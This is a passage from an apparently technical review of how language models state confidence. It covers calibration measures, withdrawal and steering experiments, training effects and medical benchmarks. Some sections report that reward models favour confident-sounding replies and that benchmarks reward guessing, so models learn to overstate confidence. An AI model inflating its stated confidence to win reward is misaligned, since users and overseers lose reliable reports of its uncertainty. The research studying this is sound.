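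The numbers varied little, since 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or higher. In the passing format, a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two, so a model gained on average by answering whenever its answer was more than 67% likely to be right. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had given a confidence of 90 or above. The largest of these models has seven billion parameters, so the correlations may be higher in current commercial models. A builder who switches from numbers to labels should still set the threshold from scratch.

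### Before or after the answer, and in which call

*CALIBER* (2026) describes a score given before the answer as the chance that the model will solve the question, whatever answer it goes on to produce. A score given afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. A builder could use the earlier score to send hard questions to a stronger model without generating an answer first, but would need the later score to decide whether to accept an answer.

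Scores given after answering are also usually better than scores given before. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), they were better calibrated and better at predicting which answers were right in nearly all the settings tested. Most of the gains were modest, and the largest were in mathematics, where working through a problem can show that it is harder than it looked.

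*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared scores given in the same reply as the answer with scores from a separate call, using 99 trivia questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the AUROC was 0.94 in the same reply and 0.96 in a separate call; for DeepSeek Flash, it was 0.96 and 0.92. These values are much higher than in most earlier tests. The models made only eight and nine errors, so the differences between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

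Asking in a separate call had a clearer effect on the level of the scores. DeepSeek Flash was right on 91% of the questions, but its average confidence in the separate call was only 78%, and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.13. A threshold set for scores given in the same reply as the answer would have sent many more of its correct answers to review. Claude Sonnet 5's ECE rose only from 0.05 to 0.07.

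A separate call also lets the builder tell the model where the answer came from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The builder could therefore lower the scores by attributing the answer to the user, but that would not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

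### One answer or several candidates

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model asked for a single score can concentrate on the answer it has already given. The usual alternative is to ask for at least the two most likely answers, with a probability for each. A stricter version adds "None of the above" as an option on open questions and requires the probabilities to add up to 100%, so any probability the model gives to another answer leaves less for its main one.

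In Merdjanovska and colleagues' test of Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, asking for two candidates raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69 and lowered the ECE from 0.24 to 0.20, but cost about a third more than asking for one score. It did not reduce clustering, as the five most common values made up 93% of scores, compared with 92% for the single score.

Adding more candidates brings no consistent benefit. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tested this with a four-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions. The AUROC was 0.77 with two candidates, 0.74 with four and 0.75 when the model had to score every option. Scoring every option gave the lowest ECE (0.22, against 0.23 for the others), but accuracy fell to 69.5%, from 72% when the model was not asked for its confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probabilities that add up to 100% improved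 calibration on several question sets but worsened it for a small model on olympiad mathematics. It is therefore reasonable to try two candidates when the possible answers are few and known, such as a list of diagnoses.

### Wording the request

Small changes in wording can decide what happens to a case. Meyer and colleagues kept each question and answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words, or asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 100%. The average score moved by 4 to 8 points, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%.

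*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested seven versions of the request for a confidence score, which varied the scale and used "probability", "certainty" or "confidence" as the key word. Stated confidence was less stable across these versions (0.91, where 1 is perfectly stable) than across different wordings of the question prompt (0.99). *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a confident tone in the prompt can also raise scores without making them more informative.

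Changing the instructions can reverse a comparison between two ways of measuring confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they read the answer's token probability.

When the prompt contained only the question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57, well below the 0.70 of stated confidence. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, token probability had an AUROC of 0.76, above stated confidence. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear changes. Most of the effect came from an instruction to give only a short guess. Adding a request for a probability hardly changed the ranking.

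To judge a claim that one method beats another, readers need to know the full prompts, including those that don't mention confidence. Kim and Kang recommend reporting these prompts, the rule for marking answers, and a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside the ECE.

They also found that stated confidence depends on how the answer is written. When they supplied two accepted forms of the same correct trivia answer, the standard form scored 11 points higher on average than the first listed alternative. A correct answer scored on average only 6 points higher than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. In 46% of these pairs the scores were equal, and in 22% the wrong answer scored higher. Answers to a different question averaged 18%, so the scores did fall when an answer was obviously out of place.

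These were mostly models of seven to nine billion parameters, answering without reasoning first. Even so, the result matters for applications that use a model to check text from elsewhere, such as a diagnosis typed by a doctor. An abbreviation might lower the score as much as a real mistake, so the builder should set the threshold using text from the same source.

### What clustering does to thresholds and measurements

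When many answers share one score, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many go to review. In Dai and Wang's test, GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers a score of exactly 95. Raising the threshold from 95 to 96 would send all of those to review. If the threshold stayed at 95, a new model version or prompt that shifted the usual score from 95 to 94 would have the same effect, even if the answers were no less accurate.

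Merdjanovska and colleagues show the same problem with the film reviews. Rejecting the 23.6% of classifications with the lowest scores left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant moving the threshold past the next cluster and rejecting 39.7%. On these figures, rejecting a random part of that cluster would reach 98% on average with about 26% rejected. That would meet a 98% target for overall accuracy, but not a requirement that each accepted answer be at least 98% likely to be correct, because the answers in that cluster are only about 95% accurate.

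Clustering also makes the ECE depend heavily on how the researcher groups the scores. For GPT-5.2 on the academic questions, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten groups of equal width and 0.051 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers, using the same answers both times. Equal-width grouping puts most answers into one or two groups near the top of the scale, while the other method splits answers that all scored 95 across different groups, with no basis in the scores for which answer goes where. On the 0–20 scale the two results were much closer, at 0.054 and 0.048.

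A low ECE may also mean only that the scores barely vary. Ghosh and colleagues converted the five labels to probabilities and recalibrated them. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, these scores had an ECE of 0.04, better than the 0.07 for sampling agreement. But they stayed close to the average accuracy and had only half the resolution of sampling agreement. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between groups of answers with different scores.

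The ranking of methods can depend on how a researcher draws a graph. A common summary plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected and takes the area under the curve. If a method has few distinct scores, the graph has few points, and the researcher must choose how to join them. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods. Sampling agreement, based on four samples, came first when they joined the points with straight lines (0.81) and last when they used steps (0.68). Asking for a single score ranked second with straight lines and fourth with steps. Token probability, which takes many values, scored 0.72 either way. They recommend steps because straight lines include accuracies that no threshold can achieve.

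They also propose a way to get finer scores from the same request. When a model writes "95", it assigns a probability to every digit that could have appeared in each position. Their method takes the average digit in each position, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

On the film reviews, this turned eight distinct scores into 630, and the software could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of classifications instead of 39.7%. Random selection within the cluster would still need slightly fewer rejections. Across the four tasks, the AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, so most of the gain came from having more thresholds to choose from rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

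Recalibrating scores is pointless if almost all of them are at the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes checking for this before any calibration, and rejecting any combination of model and request format that fails the check. The same model might still give usable scores if asked in a different way.

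## What the score measures inside the model

Changing the scale or wording of the request can spread the scores out, but the scores can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the process that produces them depends on correctness. Stated confidence may be a noisy estimate of the chance that the answer is right, or it may combine that estimate with the model's tendency to stick to its answer, which need not depend on correctness.

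Averaging several ratings of the same answer should bring the score closer to the truth if its errors are random. But if the score partly reflects the model's readiness to stand by the answer, averaging only measures that readiness more precisely. Suppose the model rates one answer 90 and another 60, though the evidence for both is equally strong. If the difference is noise, the model should be no more likely to stand by the higher-rated answer later. If it reflects readiness, the model should stand by that answer more often, even though it is no more likely to be right.

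### Rating an answer, then keeping or withdrawing it

Kumaran designed the June 2026 answer-withdrawal experiment to tell these accounts apart. It follows earlier experiments in which a rat judges which odour dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial.

The model first answers a question. In a separate step, it rates its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or by choosing one of ten labels. After the rating, the model is told for the first time that it can keep or withdraw the answer. Because the rating comes before that choice, researchers can check how well the rating predicts whether the answer was right and whether the model kept it.

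Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning first. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning mode on reasoned before answering. All eight models answered ten-option science questions from the MMLU-Pro test and SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice. The reasoning models also answered two sets of expert questions, one of them Humanity's Last Exam.

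Kumaran subtracts one AUROC from the other and calls the result the decision–truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model kept had a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer it withdrew. A gap of zero means the ratings predict both outcomes equally well.

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the gap averaged +0.16. The AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. The gap was about as large in the reasoning models (median +0.16) as in the others (+0.13), and it remained when Kumaran removed a sentence urging caution from the prompt. Token probability had no reliable gap. In the four non-reasoning models, its gap averaged only +0.015, so it predicted the model's decisions about as well as it predicted correctness.

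A model's confidence score can predict which answers the model will withdraw better than it predicts which are correct, even if the score contains only an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withdraws every answer it rated below 60, its ratings predict withdrawal perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly they predict correctness.

### Removing what token probability explains

Kumaran needed a measure of the evidence behind each answer that did not come from the rating, and used token probability. In the non-reasoning models, token probability predicted correctness better than the labelled ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. For each model and question set, Kumaran fitted a line that predicts the rating from token probability and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. This amounts to comparing answers that have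 the same token probability but different ratings.

In all eight combinations of model and question set, the part of the labelled ratings not shared with token probability predicted which answers the model would keep, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. Among answers with the same token probability, the model was more likely to keep the higher-rated ones, but they were no more likely to be right. When Kumaran instead removed from token probability whatever it shared with the ratings, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and whether the model would keep the answer (0.63).

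Kumaran argues that this rules out the noise account, because if the remainder were noise it should predict nothing. But that holds only if the noise enters as the model writes its rating. If a model overestimates an answer both times, the error will raise the rating and also lead the model to keep the answer, without any separate signal of readiness. The result shows that part of the score predicts the model's later behaviour but carries no information about correctness. A threshold on the score will let some answers through because of that part, whether it is readiness or a repeated misjudgement.

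The test is weaker for reasoning models. After a long chain of reasoning, a model is usually almost certain which answer to write next, so the probability of that answer reflects little of the doubt that arose during the reasoning. Subtracting that probability may therefore leave information about correctness in the remainder. Kumaran could obtain token probabilities in only 7 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in 4 of those 7. The gap appeared in 15 of the 16 combinations, but the evidence that the extra part is unrelated to correctness is much weaker for these models. Stated confidence may also be the best single score available for them.

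Ratings must also vary to predict a model's decisions. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a numerical confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, and those numbers did not predict its decisions. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues reported a similar failure in five small models whose scores were mostly 90 or above. The correlation between stated confidence and the study's behavioural and internal measures of confidence was only 0.086, though those measures agreed moderately with each other.

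### Probing and steering Gemma 4

As a model processes each token, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these activations. Kumaran took Gemma 4's activations immediately after it answered, before it received the request to keep or withdraw the answer. A probe predicting whether the model would keep or withdraw its answer reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one predicting whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

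Some difference in that direction is expected, because the decision depends on the model's own activations, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. Two other results are more informative. The correctness probe did about as well as token probability and the two kinds of rating combined, so it found no accurate self-assessment that those scores had missed. The pattern of activations that best predicted the decision was also almost unrelated to the pattern that best predicted correctness (their cosine similarity was −0.01, where 1 means identical). If the model decided by estimating correctness, the two patterns should overlap.

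The decision whether to withdraw an answer also looked nearly settled at this early stage. Activations along the pattern that predicted the decision formed two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withdrew. A probe for the decision reached only 0.68 before the model had begun to answer, so most of this information appears once the model has an answer to assess.

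Kumaran tested whether the activations affect the decision by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. The pattern was the difference between activations on highly rated and poorly rated answers, minus the part it shared with an equivalent pattern for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it withdraw more answers. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already kept most answers. Steering with the pattern specific to token probability also changed how many answers the model withdrew, so both signals influence the decision. Kumaran ran this test only on Gemma 4 because the two patterns were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

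These results matter for applications that ask a model for a confidence score and then ask whether it really wants to submit the answer. The second reply draws on much the same internal assessment as the score, so it is poor evidence that a highly scored answer is right. Requiring both a high score and a confirmation therefore gives less protection than two independent checks would.

### How a model forms the score

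An earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), traced where the score comes from and considered two possibilities. A model might work out its confidence when asked for it, by looking back over the question and answer. Or it might assess the answer while producing it, store the assessment, and report it when asked.

The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 on trivia questions. In the prompt, a line break followed the answer, and the model gave its rating later. A model's computation at any token can use only that token and earlier ones, so at the line break it could use the answer but had no indication that a rating would follow. If activations at the line break affect the rating, some assessment of the answer must already exist there.

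Several experiments found that they do:

- Steering the activations at the line break raised or lowered the rating. Steering at the very next token had no effect.
- The researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed.
- They stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer when it produced the rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. When they stopped it from looking back at the line break instead, up to 21% changed.

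In the last result, most ratings stayed the same without the line break, so it is not the only route. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, possibly because the information had spread through the words in between. The general pattern also appeared on mathematics and academic questions, in a smaller Qwen model, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

The stored assessment contains information beyond token probability. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe the assessment as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was no better at predicting correctness than the answer's average token probability, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.75 respectively.

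If the model has largely completed its assessment before the request, rewording the request mainly changes how the model reports that assessment. This may be why a shorter scale did more to spread out GPT-5.2's scores than to make them more informative. Letting a model reason before it gives a rating is different because it gives the model more text on which to base the assessment.

The weak link between a model's stated confidence and its token probability holds across many models. In August 2026, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compared the two scores in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The average correlation was 0.135 across individual questions and 0.48 after averaging the scores for each combination of model, task and prompt. An overall comparison can therefore make the two scores look interchangeable even when they differ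 on which answers are doubtful. This difference matters when using a confidence threshold, because the threshold is applied to individual answers.

### Components that raise scores on wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence score when its answer is wrong. They tested a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.2 model, each with about three billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that changed only the answer, replacing it with the right one. They then selected the cases where the right answer made the model markedly less likely to give a high score, and traced which components caused the difference.

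In each model, fewer than 0.6% of the connections produced most of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high scores over low ones in these cases. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for all three question sets. They responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right. This fits Kumaran's finding that part of the score is unrelated to correctness, although the models here were much smaller.

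Weakening these components lowered the scores. On PopQA, a set of questions about both little-known and famous facts, the Qwen model's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and the Llama model's fell from 0.570 to 0.020. The improvement was smaller on academic multiple-choice questions.

A lower ECE did not always mean a more useful confidence score. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the output of the Llama components with an average, the ECE was 0.018 and the Brier score was 0.161. A gentler adjustment left the ECE higher, at 0.063, but gave a better Brier score of 0.146. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and it reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Replacing the output with an average must therefore have separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the gentler adjustment did.

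Other work suggests that models may hold more information than they report. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) studied a model that predicts future events and found that probes on its activations recovered a well-calibrated signal that its stated probabilities distorted. The paper concludes that overconfidence is more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge. In that setting, though, the probability is the answer itself, not a rating of an answer. Kumaran's correctness probe on Gemma 4 picked up little that the existing scores had missed, so a better readout may not always exist.

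### How training encourages high scores

Companies train chat models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Later, in preference training, people compare pairs of replies and a separate reward model learns which replies they prefer. The chat model then learns to produce replies that the reward model rates highly.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a model's probabilities were consistently too high or too low, simply rescaling them would improve its predictions, and training should already have found that improvement. The paper also reprints OpenAI results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards. These results concern token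 probability, but stated confidence also changes in the later stages of training.

Leng, Huang and colleagues showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (October 2024) that reward models rate replies that state high confidence more highly, whatever the quality of the answer. They took pairs of replies, one better and one worse, and added a random confidence score to each. When they attached a high score (7 to 10) to one copy of a reply and a low score (0 to 3) to another, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the reply was the worse of its pair. A chat model trained with such a reward model can therefore earn more reward by stating higher confidence, without improving its answer.

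They then trained a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters in two ways. One used ordinary preference training. The other added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model's bias acted directly on the scores. These are the resulting AUROCs when the model answered without reasoning first:

| Question set | Before preference training | After ordinary training | After training with confidence requests |
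|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Science exam questions | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Counting objects | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training had a mixed effect. AUROC rose on the science questions, and ECE improved on four of the six sets. Training with confidence requests removed nearly all of the model's already weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The harm is thus clearest when the biased reward acts directly on the confidence score. The models were small and their scores were poor before this training, so the size of the effect may be different in current commercial models.

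A comparison across more models supports the same conclusion. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found an average ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence in models trained to follow instructions and 0.191 in models with only pretraining. However, the prompts differed, and those for the models with only pretraining included two worked examples with confidence scores. Such examples can change the scores a model gives, so training may not account for the whole difference.

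Current testing methods give developers little reason to correct this. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average even at *p* = 0.01. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guidelines an admission of uncertainty could still rank below a fair reply containing false statements. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising wrong answers accordingly.

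This argument explains why models guess, but not why they state high confidence in their guesses. On such a benchmark, a model could answer every question and attach 10% confidence to its guesses without losing points. The grading doesn't reward models for admitting doubt, and preference training can reward them for sounding sure. Neither study shows how much each contributes to overconfidence in models now on sale.

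Later experiments support the idea that the training reward affects calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (July 2026) compared rewards in three models with two to four billion parameters. Rewards based almost entirely on correctness left the models more overconfident than rewards that also penalised the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Training that rewards accurate confidence scores is therefore one possible remedy, at least for poor calibration.

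### Why confidence guides abstention while the stakes do not

Kumaran's results seem to conflict with the RiskEval test, in which models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. If confidence predicts which answers a model keeps, one might expect the model to keep fewer as the penalty rises.

The two findings concern different steps. A model first forms an internal confidence, then compares it with a threshold. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers the model keeps above those it withdraws. It is the same for a low or high threshold, as long as the ranking predicts the choices equally well. A higher penalty should raise the threshold without changing the ranking. In RiskEval the threshold barely moved, but confidence could still determine which answers fell below it.

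Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested both steps in work first released in March 2026 and later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence, measured as recalibrated token probability, was about 77%. The chance of abstaining fell gradually, by about 12 points for each ten-point rise in confidence.

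They also showed that internal confidence affects whether the model answers or abstains. Gemma 3 abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from moving confidence between the possible answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter came from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

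The decisions to abstain followed confidence closely but were not very effective. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. For all four models in the study, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after allowing for token probability, but it was a worse guide to correctness. Kumaran's June experiment later examined that mismatch directly.

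An instruction that names the threshold can change how confident a model must be before it answers, but models differ in how much weight they give the instruction relative to their own confidence. In GPT-4o, one extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of the instructed threshold, compared with 1.49 for a Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3. A model that weighted the two equally would have a figure of 1. RiskEval got different results with instructions that stated only the penalties, but it also used newer models, which may explain part of the difference.

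A model that abstains at the wrong times may still give confidence scores that work when code applies the threshold. And even if a model reliably withdraws the answers it rates low, those answers may not be the wrong ones.

### Why AUROC varies so much between studies

Published AUROCs for stated confidence range from about 0.5 to above 0.9. These results can all be correct, because an AUROC measures how well a score performs on a particular set of questions, not a fixed property of the model.

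With ten confidence labels, Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 on the trivia questions that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used. In Kumaran's June tests, on harder multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 and the three other non-reasoning models scored no higher than 0.65 with labels.

A model can get a high AUROC because a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. It gives every easy question a confidence score of 90 and every hard one a score of 60. These scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either half, yet the AUROC over the whole test is about 0.85. If an application sends the model only the hard questions, the AUROC falls to 0.5. A result from a broad test can therefore be a poor guide for a hospital department that sees mostly difficult cases.

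AUROC also varies between models. In Leng and colleagues' tests before they corrected the reward, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 across versions of two models with seven and eight billion parameters. The scale study tested much larger and newer models, including GPT-5.2, and reported AUROCs up to 0.88. The studies also used different questions and prompts, so the gap between their results does not measure progress alone.

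Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, held more of these conditions fixed and used token probability instead of stated confidence. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters answered the same 5,000 trivia questions, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. The most accurate model had the lowest AUROC. For every model, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions, and it was less informative on a second set of questions than on the first.

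Mistakes in marking the answers can also change the result. In July 2026, Cacioli corrected an automatic marker that had missed 53% of the answers that people judged correct from one model, and 26% from another. It often failed when the right answer appeared inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the Mistral model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four to the third most informative.

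## How well stated confidence has worked in medical tests

Medical researchers have tested stated confidence on exam questions, invented case descriptions, hospital records and images. Exam questions are popular because each has one agreed answer, so software can mark thousands of them. But they differ from a doctor's work, because a doctor isn't given a list containing the right answer and may be missing important facts. Several models' confidence scores were well calibrated on exam questions but badly calibrated on harder material.

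### Exam questions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties. GPT-4 rewrote each question twice in a different style, which made 1,965 questions in all. The models chose one of four options and divided 100% among the four. These are the results for seven of the models:

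| Model | Right | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4 | 76.4 |

No model's average confidence was more than six points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. GPT-4o's difference of 5.4 points would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60 if its scores followed a bell curve. Four of the 12 models stated slightly higher average confidence on wrong answers. One of the four was Llama-OpenBio-70B, a biomedical model, so specialising in medicine did not guarantee better confidence scores.

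The weaker models also tended to state higher confidence. Qwen2-7B was about 30 points overconfident, while GPT-4o was about 11 points underconfident. Dividing 100% among the options may have contributed to GPT-4o's low confidence scores.

Boie, Reis and colleagues tested newer models in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study from the Charité hospital in Berlin. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large public set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Six models answered all 2,000 questions. In a separate request, each model then rated its confidence in each answer from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

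| Model | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy and fifth in calibration. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter. Boie and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results don't show whether a threshold on any of these scores would have separated right answers from wrong ones.

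Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of this threefold spread is probably due to chance. With 100 questions per specialty, the accuracy of a model that is right about 90% of the time will vary by about three points from one batch to another. All six models answered the same questions, so a hard batch could have raised every model's error, and picking the best and worst of 20 specialties exaggerates the difference. Gemini 2.5's accuracy varied between specialties by a standard deviation of 3.3 points, barely more than the 2.9 expected from chance. GPT-4o's varied by 6.5 points, against an expected 3.5, so specialty probably mattered for that model. Boie and colleagues did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions, either of which could explain a real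 difference between specialties.

### Why ECE is not the rate of confident errors

Boie and colleagues wrongly infer from an ECE of 0.10 that at least one in ten decisions would be confidently wrong. ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so a model that gets every question right and scores each answer 90 has an ECE of 0.10 but makes no errors. If a model instead scores every answer 95 and is right 95% of the time, its ECE is zero, but one answer in twenty is wrong and still passes a confidence threshold of 90.

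The inference is partly right for a model that is overconfident at every level of its scores. ECE then equals average confidence minus accuracy, which gives

$$\text{share of answers wrong} = \text{ECE} + (1 - \text{average confidence})$$

Such a model's error rate is at least as high as its ECE. But the formula counts all errors, including low-scoring ones that the application would send for review. Finding the rate of confident errors requires choosing a threshold and counting the wrong answers above it.

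In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%. GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.119, and 18.0% of all its answers were confident errors. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.040 and a confident error rate of 3.4%. Their accuracy differed much less, at 78.4% for GPT-4o and 82.8% for GPT-5. Five in six of GPT-4o's errors were confident, compared with one in five of GPT-5's. This is strong evidence in favour of GPT-5's scores for an application that accepts high-scored answers without review, at least on complete exam questions.

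### When the right answer is missing

Ordinary exams don't test whether a model notices that a question has no good answer. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested this with a question set called MetaMedQA. They found that even models that did well on standard medical questions had trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge, adjusting their confidence, and noticing when a question lacked the information needed to answer it.

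*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses MetaMedQA with gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5.5 on 1,373 questions. It treats four abilities as separate: whether the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, whether it notices a missing answer, whether it recognises an unanswerable question, and whether it abstains. A model may have some of these abilities without the others.

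Tahermazandarani and colleagues' second experiment shows why the separation matters. They replaced the right option in each of their 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as right. Confident errors are again wrong answers with scores above 80%, given as a share of all answers.

| Model | ECE, standard questions | Confident errors, standard questions | Chose "insufficient information", right option removed | ECE, right option removed | Confident errors, right option removed |
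|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.040 | 3.4% | 19.2% | 0.600 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 18.0% | 38.2% | 0.486 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.193 | 24.8% | 36.8% | 0.491 | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.171 | 22.2% | 15.6% | 0.814 | about 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.489 | 49.8% | 23.8% | 0.760 | 76.0% |

The published figures for Llama conflict slightly, so its rate of confident errors is approximate.

Every model chose the safe option less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o chose it twice as often as GPT-5 but also made more than twice as many confident errors. GPT-5 usually picked one of the wrong diagnoses or treatments, but its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and most of its errors stayed below the 80% threshold. Its confident errors still became more than five times as common. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 91% to 86%. GPT-4o would therefore have been the better choice for an application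 that relies on the model to decline, and GPT-5 for one that applies the 80% threshold.

Choosing by ECE would have led to the wrong model for the second application, since GPT-5's ECE was higher than GPT-4o's. GPT-5's ECE of 0.600 also exceeds the 0.499 difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, which can happen only if it was underconfident in some groups of answers. It probably gave low scores to some of its correct choices of "insufficient information". Such a score raises the ECE, but the application would send the case to a person.

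The wording of the safe option may have made the models look worse than they are. The option claimed that the information was insufficient, but removing the right answer from the list takes no information out of the question. A model that could work out the right answer might reasonably have rejected that claim, even if it would have chosen "none of the above". The test therefore measures how models behave when every substantive option is wrong, which is a real risk for software that offers a fixed list of diagnoses. It measures less directly how they behave when a patient's history is incomplete.

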